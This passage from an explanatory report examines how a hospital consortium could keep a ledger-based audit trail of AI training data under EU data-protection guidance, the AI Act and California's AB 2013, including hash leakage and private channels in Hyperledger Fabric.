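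Deletion affects replay much more. The 500 deleted images average about eight for each of the 64 stretches between D's checkpoints, so almost certainly every stretch would be missing some. The regulator could skip the missing images and accept a slightly larger difference from the recorded checkpoint, but a wider tolerance makes forgery easier. It would be better to replay the chosen stretches within weeks of training, before many deletion requests arrive, and to record the result on the ledger.

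### What the European guidelines advise

The EDPB says that organisations should favour permissioned blockchains, which include consortium ledgers. They should consider other designs only for documented reasons, and in that case should also ask whether they need a blockchain at all. Some respondents to the consultation objected, and the EDPB (2026) replied that permissioned chains make it easier to allocate legal responsibilities. The four hospitals can also identify every official copy of their ledger and agree by contract to destroy them all, which nobody can do with a public chain.

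The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doesn't accept the lifetime of a blockchain as a reason to keep personal data that long, so a consortium of hospitals should set a date for deleting its ledger and keep perhaps only the last block hash. If a member hospital is outside Europe, its copy may also count as an international transfer of data, and the EDPB suggests having such members sign standard contractual clauses before they join.

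The guidelines recommend keeping personal data off the chain wherever possible. Their advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. One passage accepts a pointer, a commitment or a keyed hash (a hash that also depends on a secret key) as proof that a record exists, but a later one advises against registering plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. A root over a million salted leaves seems close to the kind of proof the board accepts, but a cautious hospital that still held the salts would treat the root as personal data.

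Data-protection law also covers the people who sign records. If a technician at D signs under her own name, Fabric stores her certificate with each record, and the EDPB counts such identifiers as personal data with their own retention limit. D could instead sign with a key assigned to the job, keep a list of who held the job in its own files, and put only a salted hash of that list on the ledger. The regulator could then find out who approved a dataset for as long as D keeps the list.

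Records are easier to correct than to erase. The board accepts that a record can sometimes be corrected by adding an entry that cancels the earlier one, even though the earlier one stays visible. That would be suitable for a wrong image count, but not for a named patient's misspelt diagnosis.

### What the law requires developers to record

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on training data requires a ledger or a cryptographic signature. The AI Act comes closest in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. *Annex IV* of the Act lists what the technical documentation for such a system must contain, including where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how people labelled it. Test logs and reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", a requirement that an ordinary signature would presumably satisfy.

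A separate duty covers automatic logs. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists their purposes as spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. These logs therefore concern the X-ray model's use on the wards, not the 12 training rounds that produced it. The distinction would be less clear if the hospitals kept training the model after its release.

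The retention periods also differ. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. They must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* shows that data protection law can change that period. D can keep its description of the dataset and labelling procedure for ten years and still delete Maria's X-ray, because the description needs no patient's name.

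These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, which include medical devices according to National Law Review, the date is 2 August 2028. If the hospitals' model is on the market before then, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

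Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must already document training and testing, show the documentation to the authorities on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation but not from the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the web crawlers used and the top 10% of the domains scraped (less for small companies), and give the period of collection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

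Providers of older models may leave out information they can't recover with reasonable effort, as long as they explain the gaps. A developer with signed manifests from the time of training would have fewer gaps to explain.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems publicly available to Californians. Its main requirement, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), is that developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites, covering twelve listed topics.

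| Duty | Concerns | Applies from | Signature or ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for high-risk systems | Development, including training and testing | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Dated and signed test reports, no ledger |
| EU automatic logs for high-risk systems | Operation | The same dates | Neither |
| EU documentation for general-purpose models | Training and testing | 2 August 2025 | Neither |
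| EU public summary of training content | Training | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | Neither |
| California's AB 2013 | Training | 1 January 2026 | Neither |

### Business secrets

Developers have resisted publishing even summaries of their training data. xAI sued over California's training data law, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he didn't rule on whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief filed in July supporting more transparency.

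The first training-data disclosures reveal little. OpenAI's, cited in Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright holder can't tell from this whether the company used a particular book. Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because a list of contents leaves out why the developer chose them, and developers tend to write a tidy account afterwards. An audit trail written during training would help with the problem of tidy accounts, but it would help explain the choice of data only if the developer also recorded reasons and approvals, as FICO does.

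A developer could let a regulator or a court check its full list of sources without making the list public. It would publish the list's Merkle root as a commitment alongside its vague summary, and open the list only to the regulator or court, which could then confirm that the list existed when the summary appeared. Neither law requires this, so an outsider currently has no way to check a summary against a fixed record.

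### What entries with only hashes reveal

A ledger with no files on it still shows who wrote each entry, when and how often. The Substra ledger that Galtier and Marini describe also shows every member the upcoming tasks. If a drug company registered a new dataset in March and scheduled 40 training tasks on it, all nine rivals would see that it had new results and was in a hurry. They might also infer the size of the dataset from the number of samples. In the hospitals' ledger, if C's update always arrives hours after the others, that suggests its computers are slow.

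Unsalted hashes can reveal business secrets just as they can reveal diagnoses. If a company registers the hash of a commercial dataset, any rival that has bought the same dataset can recognise the hash. Salting prevents this, but it also stops auditors from noticing that two companies trained on the same poisoned files. For a public dataset, the publisher's unsalted hash is probably more useful than secrecy.

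Members can hide some of the timing of their activity by writing one entry a day, including days with no activity. Each entry holds a Merkle root of all that day's records. The ledger then does not show when during the day an event happened, and a member can change that day's records undetected until it writes the entry.

### Private channels

In Hyperledger Fabric, only a channel's members hold a copy of its ledger, so two hospitals in a consortium can open their own channel to test a children's model without telling the others. Fabric can also share data with only some of a channel's members and give the rest just its hash. Since version 2.5, it can delete that data on request, which helps with erasure requests. The hash remains on the ledger, so data that could be guessed should be salted before hashing.

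A private channel weakens the audit because fewer independent parties keep the record. If consortium members A and B share a channel, they can agree to rewrite it, and nobody else has a copy to compare. If only their two orderers run the channel, it can't tolerate even one dishonest node. They could add C and D's orderers, but orderers can read everything submitted to the channel, so A and B would have to submit only hashes to keep their data private.

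The regulator also has to know that the channel exists. Otherwise the main ledger would look complete to her, since all 65 of its records would be there. The hospitals could agree to enter a salted hash of each private channel's latest block in the main ledger after every round. C and D would learn that A and B have a channel but not what is in it, and with a new salt each time they couldn't tell whether anything had changed. When A and B open the channel to the regulator, she can check it against those entries.

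Fabric does not require A and B to register their channel. The hospitals can give them a reason to do so by extending the rule against using unrecorded models, so that a model's manifests must trace back to its data through registered channels. A and B could still conceal experiments they never release.
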